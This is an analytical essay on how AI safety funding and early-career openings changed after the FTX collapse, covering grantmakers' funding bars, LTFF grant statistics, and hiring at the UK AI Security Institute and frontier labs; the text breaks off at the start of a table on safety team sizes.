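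Open Philanthropy judged applications to replace lost grants by the same standard as its other grants in these areas, though it took the benefits of stability into account. It expected its funding bar to rise and warned that a sizeable fraction of applicants might be unsuccessful. It aimed to answer non-urgent applications within six weeks but said borderline decisions could take longer.

It also declined to guarantee grantees against clawbacks. One commenter had suggested that a guarantee would spare many grantees worry and might cost little, because the estate would probably pursue few of them. Another objected that insurance can encourage lawsuits. An estate that has little reason to sue a student with no savings may well do so if a large foundation has agreed to pay.

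Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to support career transitions for individual Future Fund grantees but did not publish the number of recipients. The money would have supported about 18 people at the LTFF's average of about $42,000 per grant, or about 38 at $20,000 each.

This sum does not measure the total loss. It leaves out organisations and other recipients of the emergency programme, whose grants Open Philanthropy listed elsewhere. It also leaves out people who were turned down by Open Philanthropy, never applied, or found a job or another funder. A career-transition grant may have been smaller than the award it followed, and some recipients may have used it to move into different work. Not every applicant had an unpaid grant, since the programme was also open to people who had received their money but did not want to spend it.

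### Posts that ended, never began or were never funded

Nobody has published a count of the posts that ended because of the collapse. Kettnaker's PhD is the best-documented case, and it was only loosely connected to AI safety. Howcroft's figure of 20 university researchers is not a count of lost posts, because it covers people who received awards, whether or not their work stopped. Organisations that lost a grant may also have dismissed staff or let contracts run out, or they may have replaced the money from reserves or other donors.

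Jobs that the Future Fund had promised to fund but that never began would be easier to count. On its application form, Open Philanthropy asked applicants how much the fund had promised them and how much of that it had not paid. Adding up the unpaid amounts would give a minimum for the money promised but never paid, and the original proposals would show which grants were meant to pay one person. Open Philanthropy has not published these totals. Five months after the call for applications, someone asked in the comments how many grants it had led to, and nobody answered.

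If the Future Fund had survived and spent $100 million in 2023, the bottom of its original range, it would have created an estimated 90 to 150 places for newcomers to AI safety. AI made up 15% of its grants and investments in June 2022, and McAleese's later figure implies about 20%, so AI safety would have received $15 million to $20 million. In early 2022, $20 million in AI grants came with roughly 120 to 150 places for newcomers, and the estimate assumes the same rate for 2023.

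That estimate depends heavily on one summer course, the ML Safety Scholars Program. Without a repeat of the course, the same calculation gives only 15 to 50 places. The regranting programme, which had paid for most of the openings, was a trial due to end in the autumn of 2022. Staff thought they would probably continue it in some form, but had not decided. A budget closer to $1 billion would have raised all these numbers, but the slowdown over the summer makes such a budget look unlikely.

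Other grantmakers would have supported some of the same people, so the net loss was probably smaller. Readers of the June update noted that the LTFF had funded similar people before, and one encouraged people who wanted to train in AI safety to apply there. After the collapse, however, the Future Fund's former grantees competed with the LTFF's usual applicants for money, just as Open Philanthropy was raising its funding bar.

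## The 2023 squeeze on grants to individuals

In November 2022, the month FTX failed, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the areas it called longtermist, meaning work to protect the long-run future. These areas were AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community. It still made some urgent grants that looked very likely to meet whatever standard it set next. The pause ended around the turn of the year, but the new standard was much higher, and the shortage was not at its worst for people seeking individual grants until the summer and autumn of 2023.

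### How Open Philanthropy reset its bar

Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives, explained the method in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). Team leads ranked nearly all the grants their teams had made over the previous 18 months by asking, for any two grants, which they would keep if they could make only one. Karnofsky merged the lists and added some grants by FTX-funded grantmakers. Large grants could be split into parts in the ranking, because the first $1 million for a project may do much more good than the next.

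He and his colleagues then worked out what they could afford. At a real investment return of 5%, a funder that spends about 8% of its starting capital each year runs out in 20 years, and one that spends 5.5% runs out in 50. They divided the ranked grants into tiers, added up the cost of funding everything down to each tier, and chose a cut-off partly by intuition. They would fund grants in tier 4 or better, and tier 5 grants only under certain conditions, such as taking little time to investigate.

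About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own longtermist spending over the 18 months fell in tier 4 or better, and about 70% in tier 5 or better. The share that would still qualify was therefore between 40% and 70%, and Karnofsky's point estimate was 55%. These are shares of dollars, so they don't show how many grants or people would have missed out. One commenter counted about 142 grants in the period. Karnofsky did not publish the tiers with his post, although several grantees offered to make their own tiers public.

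The loss of FTX money was only one reason for the higher bar. Open Philanthropy's capital had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022 and had since recovered about half of the loss. The field was also growing, so more projects were competing for the same money.

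Before FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy's staff had predicted that the FTX Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars. After the collapse, they expected less than half as much future funding for work on global catastrophic risks as before. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that halving the money in a field doubles the good that the next dollar can do there. On that assumption, projects that had looked good enough to fund in 2021 were now much worse than the best unfunded alternatives.

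Even so, Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise in the coming years, because so many more good projects lacked funding. If 55% of past spending still qualified, funding for qualifying projects had to grow by about 80% to keep the total level. Berger's review suggests that the total did not fall, since grantmaking on catastrophic risks "hasn't increased much yet" and most of the growth in 2023 was in staff.

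Karnofsky also expected to end support for more projects than usual, but said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan. That protects people who already have jobs, but someone applying for a first grant gets no such notice.

### Fewer grants of the same size

The LTFF published figures for the periods before and after the worst of the shortage. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the first 16 months, and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the next 11.

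| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 | – |
| Grants paid per month | 20.4 | 12.8 | −37% |
| Amount paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million | – |
| Amount paid per month | $760,000 | $488,000 | −36% |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 | +2% |
| Acceptance rate | 37.4% | 19.3% | −18 points |

The fund saved money by supporting fewer people, while the average grant barely changed. It had considered making smaller grants instead. Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, usually set stipends at about 30% below industry pay, and wrote in the first of these reports that lower stipends might help the field survive funding shocks.

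At its earlier rate, the LTFF would have made about 225 grants in the second period, 84 more than it did. McAleese estimated in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) that about half of the fund's 2022 spending went to AI safety. If the same share applies to the missing grants, the field lost about 40 to 45 grants in 11 months. Not all of them would have gone to newcomers, because the LTFF also funded podcasts, workshops and established researchers.

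The steep fall in LTFF spending began at least six months after FTX went bankrupt, a delay the averages don't show. The LTFF raised its funding bar in late 2022 but was still spending about $1 million a month from March to May 2023. If May was typical of those three months, payments averaged only about $440,000 a month over the following ten months.

### How much of the lower acceptance rate came from more applicants

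Applications to the LTFF averaged 35 a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. This increase alone would have lowered an applicant's chances. For example, a fund that makes 20 grants a month would accept 57% of applications if it received 35 and 22% if it received 90.

Several groups were applying at once. Some had started projects when FTX money was plentiful. Others came from the technology industry. Two of them described leaving Amazon and Waymo in 2023, after layoffs there, and turning to AI safety. Graduates of the MATS research fellowship wanted money to continue the work they had begun with their mentors.

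Separating the effect of extra applications from the effect of fewer grants requires comparable monthly figures for the two periods. In the second period, the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, or about 14 of 75 a month. The 159 accepted exceeds the 141 grants it paid, presumably because some were still unpaid when the period ended. In the first period, 327 grants at an acceptance rate of 37.4% imply about 874 applications, or 55 a month.

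The fund's acceptance rate fell from 37% to 19%, roughly half because it considered more applications and half because it accepted fewer. The number it considered rose from 55 to 75 a month. If it had kept accepting 20.4 a month, the rate would have fallen to 27%, so the extra applications explain 10 points of the drop and the fewer grants explain the other 8. Doing the calculation in the opposite order attributes 7 points to extra applications and 11 to fewer grants.

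But the 874 applications are hard to reconcile with the monthly averages, which add up to nearly 1,190 over the same 16 months. The published acceptance rate may leave out withdrawn or undecided applications. Dividing the 327 grants by all 1,190 applications gives a rate of only about 28%. The higher total also means that applications were already arriving at 74 a month in the first period, compared with 75 a month in the second. On this basis, nearly all of the later drop in the acceptance rate comes from fewer grants, and the growth in applications had most of its effect before 2023.

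Fewer grants therefore account for between half and almost all of the drop. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of the squeeze because it had already varied widely before then. McAleese found that the LTFF accepted 19% of proposals in one round in 2021 and 54% in another.

### Which newcomers fell below the bar

LTFF managers score each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approves it if the average is above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 by late August. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the first increase would have ruled out 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022.

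To show donors what this meant, the Long-Term Future Fund published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). Its managers ranked six months of applications by score, then combined some of them into fictional examples of grants the fund could afford at different budgets. The table below gives the minimum budget for each example.

| Six-month budget | Matching threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
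| $1 million | above 2.9 | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months for a new master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | One year for a computer science PhD graduate whose earlier training grant had produced little ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | Six months for a junior software engineer to continue alignment research ($40,000) |

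The fund paid out about $2.9 million per six months between May 2023 and March 2024, so it could afford only some of the grants in the $5 million row. The new master's graduate, who already had a senior collaborator, might well not have received one.

Linchuan Zhang, one of the managers, also described a common borderline applicant as a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants 6 to 12 months to work on a mentor's idea. The applicant has joined reading groups and seems able, but has no exceptional achievements, and the fund's managers don't find the project compelling. Zhang thought the median such application was just above the bar before November 2022 and a little below it afterwards. So the first increase in the bar was enough to exclude many people with no track record, and the second affected people with more training.

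### Grants on hold

On 3 July 2023 the LTFF had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending at the spring rate. It was uncertain how much more money would come in, so it put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had met its standard for funding.

The shortage had been building for some time. In 2022 the fund received $7.4 million in donations and paid out about $12 million, according to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* by Linch and calebp (2023), the forum names of Zhang and fellow manager Caleb Parikh. It could not have kept spending at that rate for long even if FTX had survived. About 40% of the donations, or $3 million, came from Open Philanthropy. The other $4.4 million averaged about $370,000 a month. By August 2023 the fund expected only $120,000 a month from the public, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. Donations peak in December,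 which exaggerates the contrast, but the drop is still large. Linch and calebp blamed FTX, the needs of other organisations and poor returns on technology shares and cryptocurrency.

At the same time, Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants to the LTFF with an offer of $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million over six months. Both organizations said they wanted the LTFF to be more independent, though a commenter suspected that the fund might simply have fallen below Open Philanthropy's new funding bar. Donors used up the whole match by 21 December, so Open Philanthropy gave slightly more in those few months than in all of 2022. The change made the fund's income less predictable, but it does not explain the size of the shortage.

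In late August the managers asked the public for $2.7 million over six months, which, with the match, would let them spend about $1 million a month. By 13 September they had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match. That was enough to spend about $550,000 a month, close to the $488,000 a month the fund paid across the whole period. The bar peaked around then, and the managers lowered it to roughly its early 2023 level as more donations came in.

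Applicants also had to wait longer for answers. By September 2023 the median wait was about a month and the average about two months, although the application form promised an answer within eight weeks. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (Linch, calebp and colleagues, 2023) gives some of the reasons. The fund was holding some grants until money arrived and trying to pass others to different funders, which took time. Its higher bar also made borderline decisions harder.

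### The money that grew

McAleese estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) spent about $7 million on AI safety in 2022 and about $13 million in its first round of 2023 alone. Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, funded that round, according to SFF's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023). The growth lasted, and SFF expects to distribute $63.64 million in connection with its main 2026 round.

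Nearly all of this money went to organisations. *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs* (Austin, 2023) lists grants of $3.247 million for the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center and $492,000 for the AI Objectives Institute. The median SFF grant for AI safety was $216,000, compared with $23,000 at the LTFF. An organisation might use such a grant to hire a beginner, but beginners could not apply for one directly.

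Two new grantmakers were open to smaller projects. Lightspeed Grants, run by Habryka's organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, received about 600 applications in its first round. Applicants asked for a total of about $150 million by default, and up to $350 million if money were unlimited. Habryka, who gave these figures in a reply to *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency* (2023), expected to distribute between $5 million and $10 million. Manifund ran a regranting programme like the Future Fund's. The programme started with $1.9 million and had committed $670,000 of it when a Manifund employee replied to the same post.

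On paper, these two could more than make up for the LTFF paying out $3 million less over 11 months than it would have at its earlier rate. But Tallinn was the main donor to both SFF and Lightspeed's first round, so some of the money might have reached the field anyway. SFF also notes that some of Lightspeed's recommendations covered money that SFF or a sister organisation had already paid out, so the totals overlap. No published figure shows how much of the new money went to individuals, so the net change in support for them across all funders is unknown.

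### Was money now the main limit?

In *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (July 2023), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher living on an LTFF grant, argued that the field's main constraint was now money. For years grantmakers had told him that they had more money than good people or projects to spend it on, but in the previous month or two they had begun to say the opposite. He was relying mostly on word of mouth and did not know whether the change would last.

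Habryka's assessment of the Lightspeed round is more useful than the volume of applications, since many weak proposals could also overwhelm a grantmaker. He applied the standard he had used before the crash and found $15 million to $20 million of grants that he would have made. He thought more time might have turned up another $5 million to $10 million. That is between 10% and 20% of the default requests. At that standard, Lightspeed would have turned down most of the requested funding even with unlimited money, but there were still at least one and a half times as many good projects as it could afford.

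The LTFF's budgets support the same conclusion. Funding every application above its old threshold of 2.0 would have cost about $7.5 million per six months in 2023. Before November 2022, the fund had never spent that much in six months because too few applications were good enough. In 2023 it had enough good applications but not enough money, and it lowered its threshold when donations arrived.

Some people who replied to Wentworth disagreed with him about the largest funder, Open Philanthropy. Its staff had told one of them that the problem was too few qualified grantmakers, and other evidence supports this. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person there working full-time on grants for technical AI safety. Asya Bergal, who worked at both Open Philanthropy and the LTFF, estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy, which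 had no open call for technical safety research. So when a project had no Open Philanthropy money, often nobody there had evaluated it.

In another reply, someone pointed out that funders raise the bar when money is short. Both accounts can be true, because Open Philanthropy was saving capital for later decades and also had too few people to assess the grants it could afford at the time.

A shortage of grantmakers hurts individuals more than organisations. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants in 2022 and the LTFF made 135, although Open Philanthropy spent about 14 times as much. The commenter argued that a $10,000 grant to an unknown person may take as much work as a $1 million grant to a well-known organisation. Open Philanthropy's condition that tier 5 grants take little time to investigate probably also hurt individuals more.

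Even with more money, the LTFF would eventually have faced the same obstacle. Habryka estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff. He was confident that the next $1.3 million would be very well spent, but unsure about the value of raising more than about $2 million.

Daniel Eth, a guest manager at the LTFF, estimated what researchers were worth in money. He put the cost of a researcher only just worth funding at about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, funding that researcher indefinitely was equivalent to spending $1 million in 2023, or $1.6 million in 2028. Eth thought a decent number of researchers were worth ten times as much, and a rare few perhaps a hundred times. On these figures, excellent researchers were still far scarcer than money. But the work of newcomers near the funding bar was worth roughly what it cost, so a modest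 change in the budget could decide whether they got a grant.

Wentworth was therefore right about small grants in the second half of 2023, but the claim is too broad for the field as a whole. Applicants also learned of the shortfall late. In *A plea for more funding shortfall transparency*, a researcher reports spending about six months asking people whether to do research or earn money to donate. None of them described funding as a major bottleneck. The researcher started a project expecting a grant, which then fell through.

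### Fewer grants, more job adverts

The number of AI roles on the 80,000 Hours job board climbed throughout 2023, while the LTFF was cutting back. The two trends are compatible, partly because the drop in grants was small compared with the number of roles on the board. The LTFF paid about eight fewer grants a month, of which perhaps four would have been for AI safety. The board averaged 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023, so the loss would hardly have shown even if the board had included such grants.

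Four grants a month is nearly 50 a year, equal to more than half the estimated number of early-career jobs in the whole field (93), although the grants were shorter than jobs and some went to experienced people.

The same money also supports fewer people when it goes to organisations instead of individuals. The $3 million missing from the LTFF would have paid for about 80 average grants, while at SFF's average of $390,000 it pays for about eight. McAleese estimates that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary, so if those eight grants all went on staff earning $100,000, they would support 15 people for a year. Those people are paid for longer, and more jobs are advertised.

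Employers also had sources of money other than donations. McAleese estimated that the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London start-up, cost about $32 million in 2023 (range $19 million to $54 million). A fall in donations had little direct effect on that spending.

Some of the new jobs replaced grants. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers whom the LTFF paid to study sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable patterns inside language models. The fund later became more selective about funding this research, partly because other funders and employers now supported more of it. Those researchers had used their grants to produce results before anyone hired them. Logan Smith, who worked on the same method, had received $40,000 every six months for two years. Applicants who couldn't get a first grant in 2023 had no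 grant-funded results to show an employer.

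## Hiring at government AI safety institutes

The British government set up a new employer in AI safety in 2023, while grants to individuals were shrinking. In April it announced £100 million for an AI Foundation Model Taskforce, according to Computer Weekly, and in June the technology investor Ian Hogarth became its chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit in November, and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud.

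Other governments followed with their own institutes. According to the 2025 headcount, 75 people worked at the British institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US institute. None of the three existed in 2022, so they account for 135 of the 700 people the field gained, or 19%. These figures are rough guesses, and the British one may be too low.

### From one researcher to more than 100

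In June 2023 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. He had three years' experience in frontier AI, according to the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*. The government's first frontier AI researcher was therefore a junior hire on the 80,000 Hours scale.

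Most of those who followed were probably more senior. By the end of October the research team had tripled in size and had a combined 150 years of frontier AI experience, according to Hogarth (2023). A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, apparently from the same autumn, puts the team at 14, which would mean an average of nearly 11 years each. Even if the team had already grown to 23, its size the following February, the average would be 6.5 years. The team could have included a few beginners, but the taskforce was clearly not recruiting mainly new graduates.

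The Frontier AI Taskforce set out to hire people whom AI companies also wanted. It described persuading leading researchers to join the government as its hardest challenge, partly because pay in machine learning had risen so fast. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced two research directors, Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield from Oxford University, and a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year.

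| Date | Research or technical staff | Money |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | – | £100 million announced |
| June 2023 | 1 | – |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | – |
| February 2024 | 23 | – |
| May 2024 | more than 30 | – |
| 2025/26 | – | £66 million for the year |
| 2026 | more than 100 | – |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | – | £60 million a year planned |
| October 2026 | – | £120 million more announced |

After 13 months, the first £100 million had funded about 30 research posts, the number given in the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The team had grown by about two people a month since February. At that rate it would have reached about 45 by December 2024, short of its target.

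The size of the institute in 2026 is less certain. Its website lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams, but The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives roughly 100 employees in total. One figure may be wrong or out of date, or people on loan from other employers may be counted differently in each.

### A flat budget, then a large increase

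The growth was due to stop in 2026. DSIT (2025) planned to cut the institute's budget from £66 million to £60 million in 2026/27 and hold it there for four years, to "maintain current operations". Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government had promised this four-year total of £240 million in June 2025. Because the budget would stay level in cash terms, it would buy less each year as prices rose.

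A stop in growth would have affected juniors most, for the same reason as in the rest of the field. The institute's technical staff grew by about 70 between May 2024 and 2026, or 35 a year. If 10% of staff also left each year and were replaced, the institute hired about 41 technical people a year. If 6% to 30% of those hires were early-career, it filled between two and 12 early-career posts a year. With 100 technical staff, no growth and the same rate of departures, it would hire ten people a year, at most three of them for early-career posts.

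On 24 October 2026, the government announced another £120 million for the institute (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The announcement gives no period for the spending. If the money were spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

Salaries take up a fairly small part of the institute's budget. Its highest advertised pay is £145,000, and its pension contribution adds about £22,000. If 100 technical staff were all paid at that rate, they would cost about £17 million a year before employer's national insurance, or 28% of a £60 million budget. The rest has to cover other staff, computing and outside research.

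A researcher on the lowest advertised grade costs about £82,000 a year including pension, so 12 would cost about £1 million, or 2.5% of the possible £40 million annual increase. The institute could hire many more beginners if its managers wanted them and had time to supervise them.

The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. The taskforce had the same budget in 2023. If the lab hires at the same pace, it will have about 30 researchers in late 2027. Judging by the first wave, few of them will be new graduates.

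### More than half of the public-sector adverts

The British institute accounted for 215 of the 386 public-sector postings in the three-year job-board data, or about six a month. Anthropic had only slightly more in the same data, with 253. The other 171 public-sector postings came from bodies around the world, including British ones such as the Competition and Markets Authority.

Subtracting the institute's postings from the public-sector totals shows how different its needs were from those of other public-sector employers. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a posting can have more than one tag.

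| Skill tag | UK AI Security Institute (215 postings) | Other public institutions (171 postings) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 117 (54%) | 69 (40%) |
| Policy | 84 (39%) | 128 (75%) |
| Software engineering | 71 (33%) | 20 (12%) |

Outside the institute, the board listed 20 government roles for software engineers in three years. Of the institute's 71 engineering roles, 45 were also tagged for research skills. Newcomers to policy had more public employers to choose from, although those jobs usually have stricter nationality rules.

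The timing of the adverts fits the institute's growth. 80,000 Hours found that government postings briefly overtook nonprofit ones in early 2024, about a year after the first £100 million of funding, when the institute was growing from 23 researchers to more than 30. The published series doesn't show which employers were behind the rise, so other governments may have contributed.

The 215 adverts do not represent 215 jobs. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute's recruitment page had eight listings. Four were "expressions of interest", which invite people to leave their details for possible future roles, and at least three of the others were for a senior engineer or a team lead. This was 12 days before the Treasury's announcement, so the listings reflect hiring under the flat budget.

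### Which posts a beginner could get

The AI Security Institute advertises technical jobs in five grades, from Level 3 at £65,000–£75,000 to Level 7 at £145,000. A person with under two years' experience would most likely start at Level 3. The clearest example of an entry-level post from 2026 is in the team that studies how AI systems influence people. It lasts six months, more like a grant to an individual than a first permanent job. The *Research Assistant* advert describes the post as particularly suitable for recent master's graduates and early-stage PhD students. The minimum qualification is a bachelor's degree, but candidates also need experience running experiments on people and strong knowledge of advanced statistics.

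Other adverts are open to juniors but list criteria that few beginners meet. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert of September 2026 sought people from junior to principal level for a team that attacks the safeguards of AI models. It described a good fit as someone with peer-reviewed publications at leading machine learning venues. The institute treats its criteria as examples and does not expect one person to meet them all, but a "junior" hire is probably someone finishing a PhD.

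The AI Security Institute team studying whether models can hide their reasoning was also open to a range of experience, but it expected to hire at Level 4, which pays £85,000–£95,000, or at Level 5 for exceptional candidates. Even so, its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert lists blog posts as acceptable evidence of good work and training through MATS as a useful signal. A recent MATS fellow with a strong project might get this job with less than two years of paid experience, in which case the fellowship would have provided experience that the institute did not have to.

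The AI Security Institute's *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* advert was unusually open about training on the job. The institute offered mentorship and cared more about engineering ability and "trajectory than a long security CV". But it wanted people who could already write production-quality code quickly, so the post would suit someone moving from a technology company better than a new graduate.

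Adverts that claimed to cover all levels of seniority started at different pay levels. One that Jobijoba reposted in April 2025 started at Level 3 and said a PhD was not necessary. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* and *Research Scientist* adverts started at Level 4. Counting every advert with the words "all ranges of seniority" as a junior opening would therefore give too high a total.

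Level 3 pay has not kept up with prices. The total was £65,000–£75,000 in both April 2025 and September 2026. Basic salary rose from £35,720 to £39,850, but the institute reduced the technical allowance by the same amount. The change does increase the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of basic salary and excludes the allowance. The pay is still high compared with many first research jobs, and a Level 3 post probably attracts applicants with more experience than it needs.

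These are a handful of more than 200 adverts, and only the research assistant post is plainly aimed at beginners. They suggest that the early-career share is closer to the bottom of the 6% to 30% range used above, at least for people with under two years' experience. At that share, the institute would hire perhaps two to five such people a year while growing, and at most one a year while its budget was flat.

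### Internships and placements

There are several ways to work for a government without a civil service job. In summer 2026 the AI Security Institute submitted projects for fellows at GovAI, an AI governance research centre. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* says the track covers work other than traditional research, such as policy memos and project management. A fellow on one of the institute's projects can show it their work before applying for a job there, although GovAI chooses and employs the fellows.

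The Alan Turing Institute's *Turing Internship Network* offered six paid placements at the institute and the Ministry of Justice, starting around May 2026 and lasting three to 12 months. The placements covered AI safety, the environment and justice, so perhaps two of the six were in safety. Only current PhD students in the UK and Ireland, and people who had finished in the previous six months, could apply.

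### Nationality, vetting and location

The AI Security Institute can sponsor visas for technical posts, which are open to almost any nationality. Applicants for policy and operations posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship, EU settled status or indefinite leave to remain in the UK. Indian graduates therefore qualify by citizenship, but American graduates normally need a right to settle in the UK first.

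Security vetting adds a second test, which depends on where people have lived:

- All successful candidates go through a criminal record check and a baseline check of identity and background.
- For most research posts, the institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorist check, which usually requires at least two years of recent UK residence.
- Some posts, including the security engineering one, require security clearance (SC). The institute's careers page gives two years of residence for this as well, but the adverts say five.
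- The highest level, developed vetting, usually requires ten years or more.

Applicants do not need clearance in advance, because the institute sponsors them through the process, but some have not lived in Britain long enough to qualify. A student who came for a one-year master's is too recent an arrival for the counter-terrorist check, while a British classmate with the same grades and no more experience passes easily. The institute prefers applicants who can pass this check but does not strictly require it, so the foreign student could still get a research job, but not one that requires Security Check (SC) clearance.

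Most posts are in central London. The model transparency team wants people in the office three days a week, and other teams allow work from government offices in six cities, including Edinburgh, Cardiff and Salford. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* advert included a request to stay for at least 24 months. That suits someone who wants a stable first job but rules out a student taking a year away from a PhD. In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute also announced a San Francisco office, which put it closer to the AI companies.

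### The United States, the EU and smaller institutes

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It was much smaller than its British counterpart, with ten people in the 2025 headcount. If 30% of them were early-career, that would be about three people. The job-board data also suggest that it was small, because its postings must be among the 171 from public institutions other than the British institute, and that total also covers every other US agency.

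Federal policy in 2025 was particularly hard on newcomers. President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January, and in February his administration began dismissing probationary employees, most of whom were in their first year or two in a post.

The effect on AI safety staff is hard to separate from the rest. Job-board searches for Washington roles rose that February, but the people searching could have been dismissed staff, worried staff or outsiders who had lost a promised job. Even closing the whole centre would have removed only about ten safety jobs, by the 2025 estimate. The larger loss for beginners was probably in other agencies, where people with policy skills often get their first government job.

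US policy showed signs of changing in May 2026, when The Star reported that the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting AI models, with some similarities to the British approach. The rules could create federal testing jobs, but the government could instead give the work to contractors or to the AI companies' own auditors.

The European AI Office, set up in 2024, enforces the EU's AI law, so many of its staff are likely to be lawyers and policy officials. Over three years, the job board listed only a few roles at EU institutions and in member states, and a few in Singapore and Australia. Canada has its own institute, but the analyst did not mention any Canadian roles. These numbers are low partly because the job board mostly covers the UK and US, so they do not prove that the institutes hired almost nobody.

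### Did government hiring open places elsewhere?

An institute that hires mostly experienced people could help beginners indirectly. When a senior researcher leaves a nonprofit for the government, the nonprofit may promote someone to replace them and hire a junior into the promoted person's old job. The British institute's growth could therefore have created early-career openings at other organisations, which its own job adverts would not show.

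The AI Security Institute's known hires give only weak support to the idea that its recruiting opens jobs for beginners elsewhere. The institute says its technical staff have experience from industry, academic and nonprofit labs, but gives no numbers for each. The Star mentions intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but not nonprofits. Irving came from DeepMind and Summerfield from Oxford, while Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led a team at OpenAI. A vacancy at DeepMind or OpenAI is more likely to go to an experienced researcher than to a beginner, and Rajkumar, who paused a PhD, left no job to fill.

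Neither the staff biographies nor the job-board data show whether the previous employers refilled the posts. To test the idea, someone would have to list where the institute's first 100 technical staff came from, then ask each employer whether it hired a replacement and how much experience that person had. Senior staff have also left the institute. It now lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, and in October 2026 it was inviting expressions of interest for a research director. Until it replaces them, it has fewer senior staff to supervise juniors.

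## Hiring by safety teams at frontier labs

Anthropic and OpenAI, which competed with the British government for researchers, grew fast in 2023. Anthropic went from 85 staff to 300 during the year, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770, according to The Information. In the same year, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) cut its monthly grants by more than a third.

Investors and customers paid for the labs' growth. Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion by then and OpenAI $11 billion. The losses that hit grantmakers in 2022 seem to have done little damage to the labs' budgets. Anthropic kept the $500 million that FTX had invested in it.

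It is less clear how much of the growth went to safety. An outside estimate from about the same time put Anthropic's staff at 164, of whom 10 to 40 (6% to 24%) worked on safety. At that share, the 215 people Anthropic added in 2023 would have included 13 to 52 safety staff. The LTFF's cuts led to an estimated 40 to 45 fewer AI safety grants over 11 months, so Anthropic alone may have added about as many safety jobs as the field lost grants. Probably few of the students and recent graduates who missed a grant could have got one of those jobs.

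By the same estimate, a safety employee at Anthropic cost about $600,000 a year including overheads, as much as 16 average LTFF grants. The highest estimate for the whole safety team, $32 million a year, was still less than 0.5% of what Anthropic had raised. Within the limits of a lab's income, its executives decide how much to spend on safety.

That limit is now much further away. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $4 billion in July 2025 and more than $9 billion by January 2026, and the company told investors to expect over $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the stock market filing, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. At the 2023 cost, another 100 safety staff would use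 about 0.05% of that cash each year.

Google DeepMind doesn't need to raise money from outside investors because Google owns it. Since 2016 it has had a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. In early 2025 Rohin Shah, who leads the team, was unsure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on the team alone.

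### How large the teams are

Most of the available figures come from outsiders, who drew the boundaries of "safety" in different ways.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | – | – | 16–26 | Calculated from the team's later size and growth |
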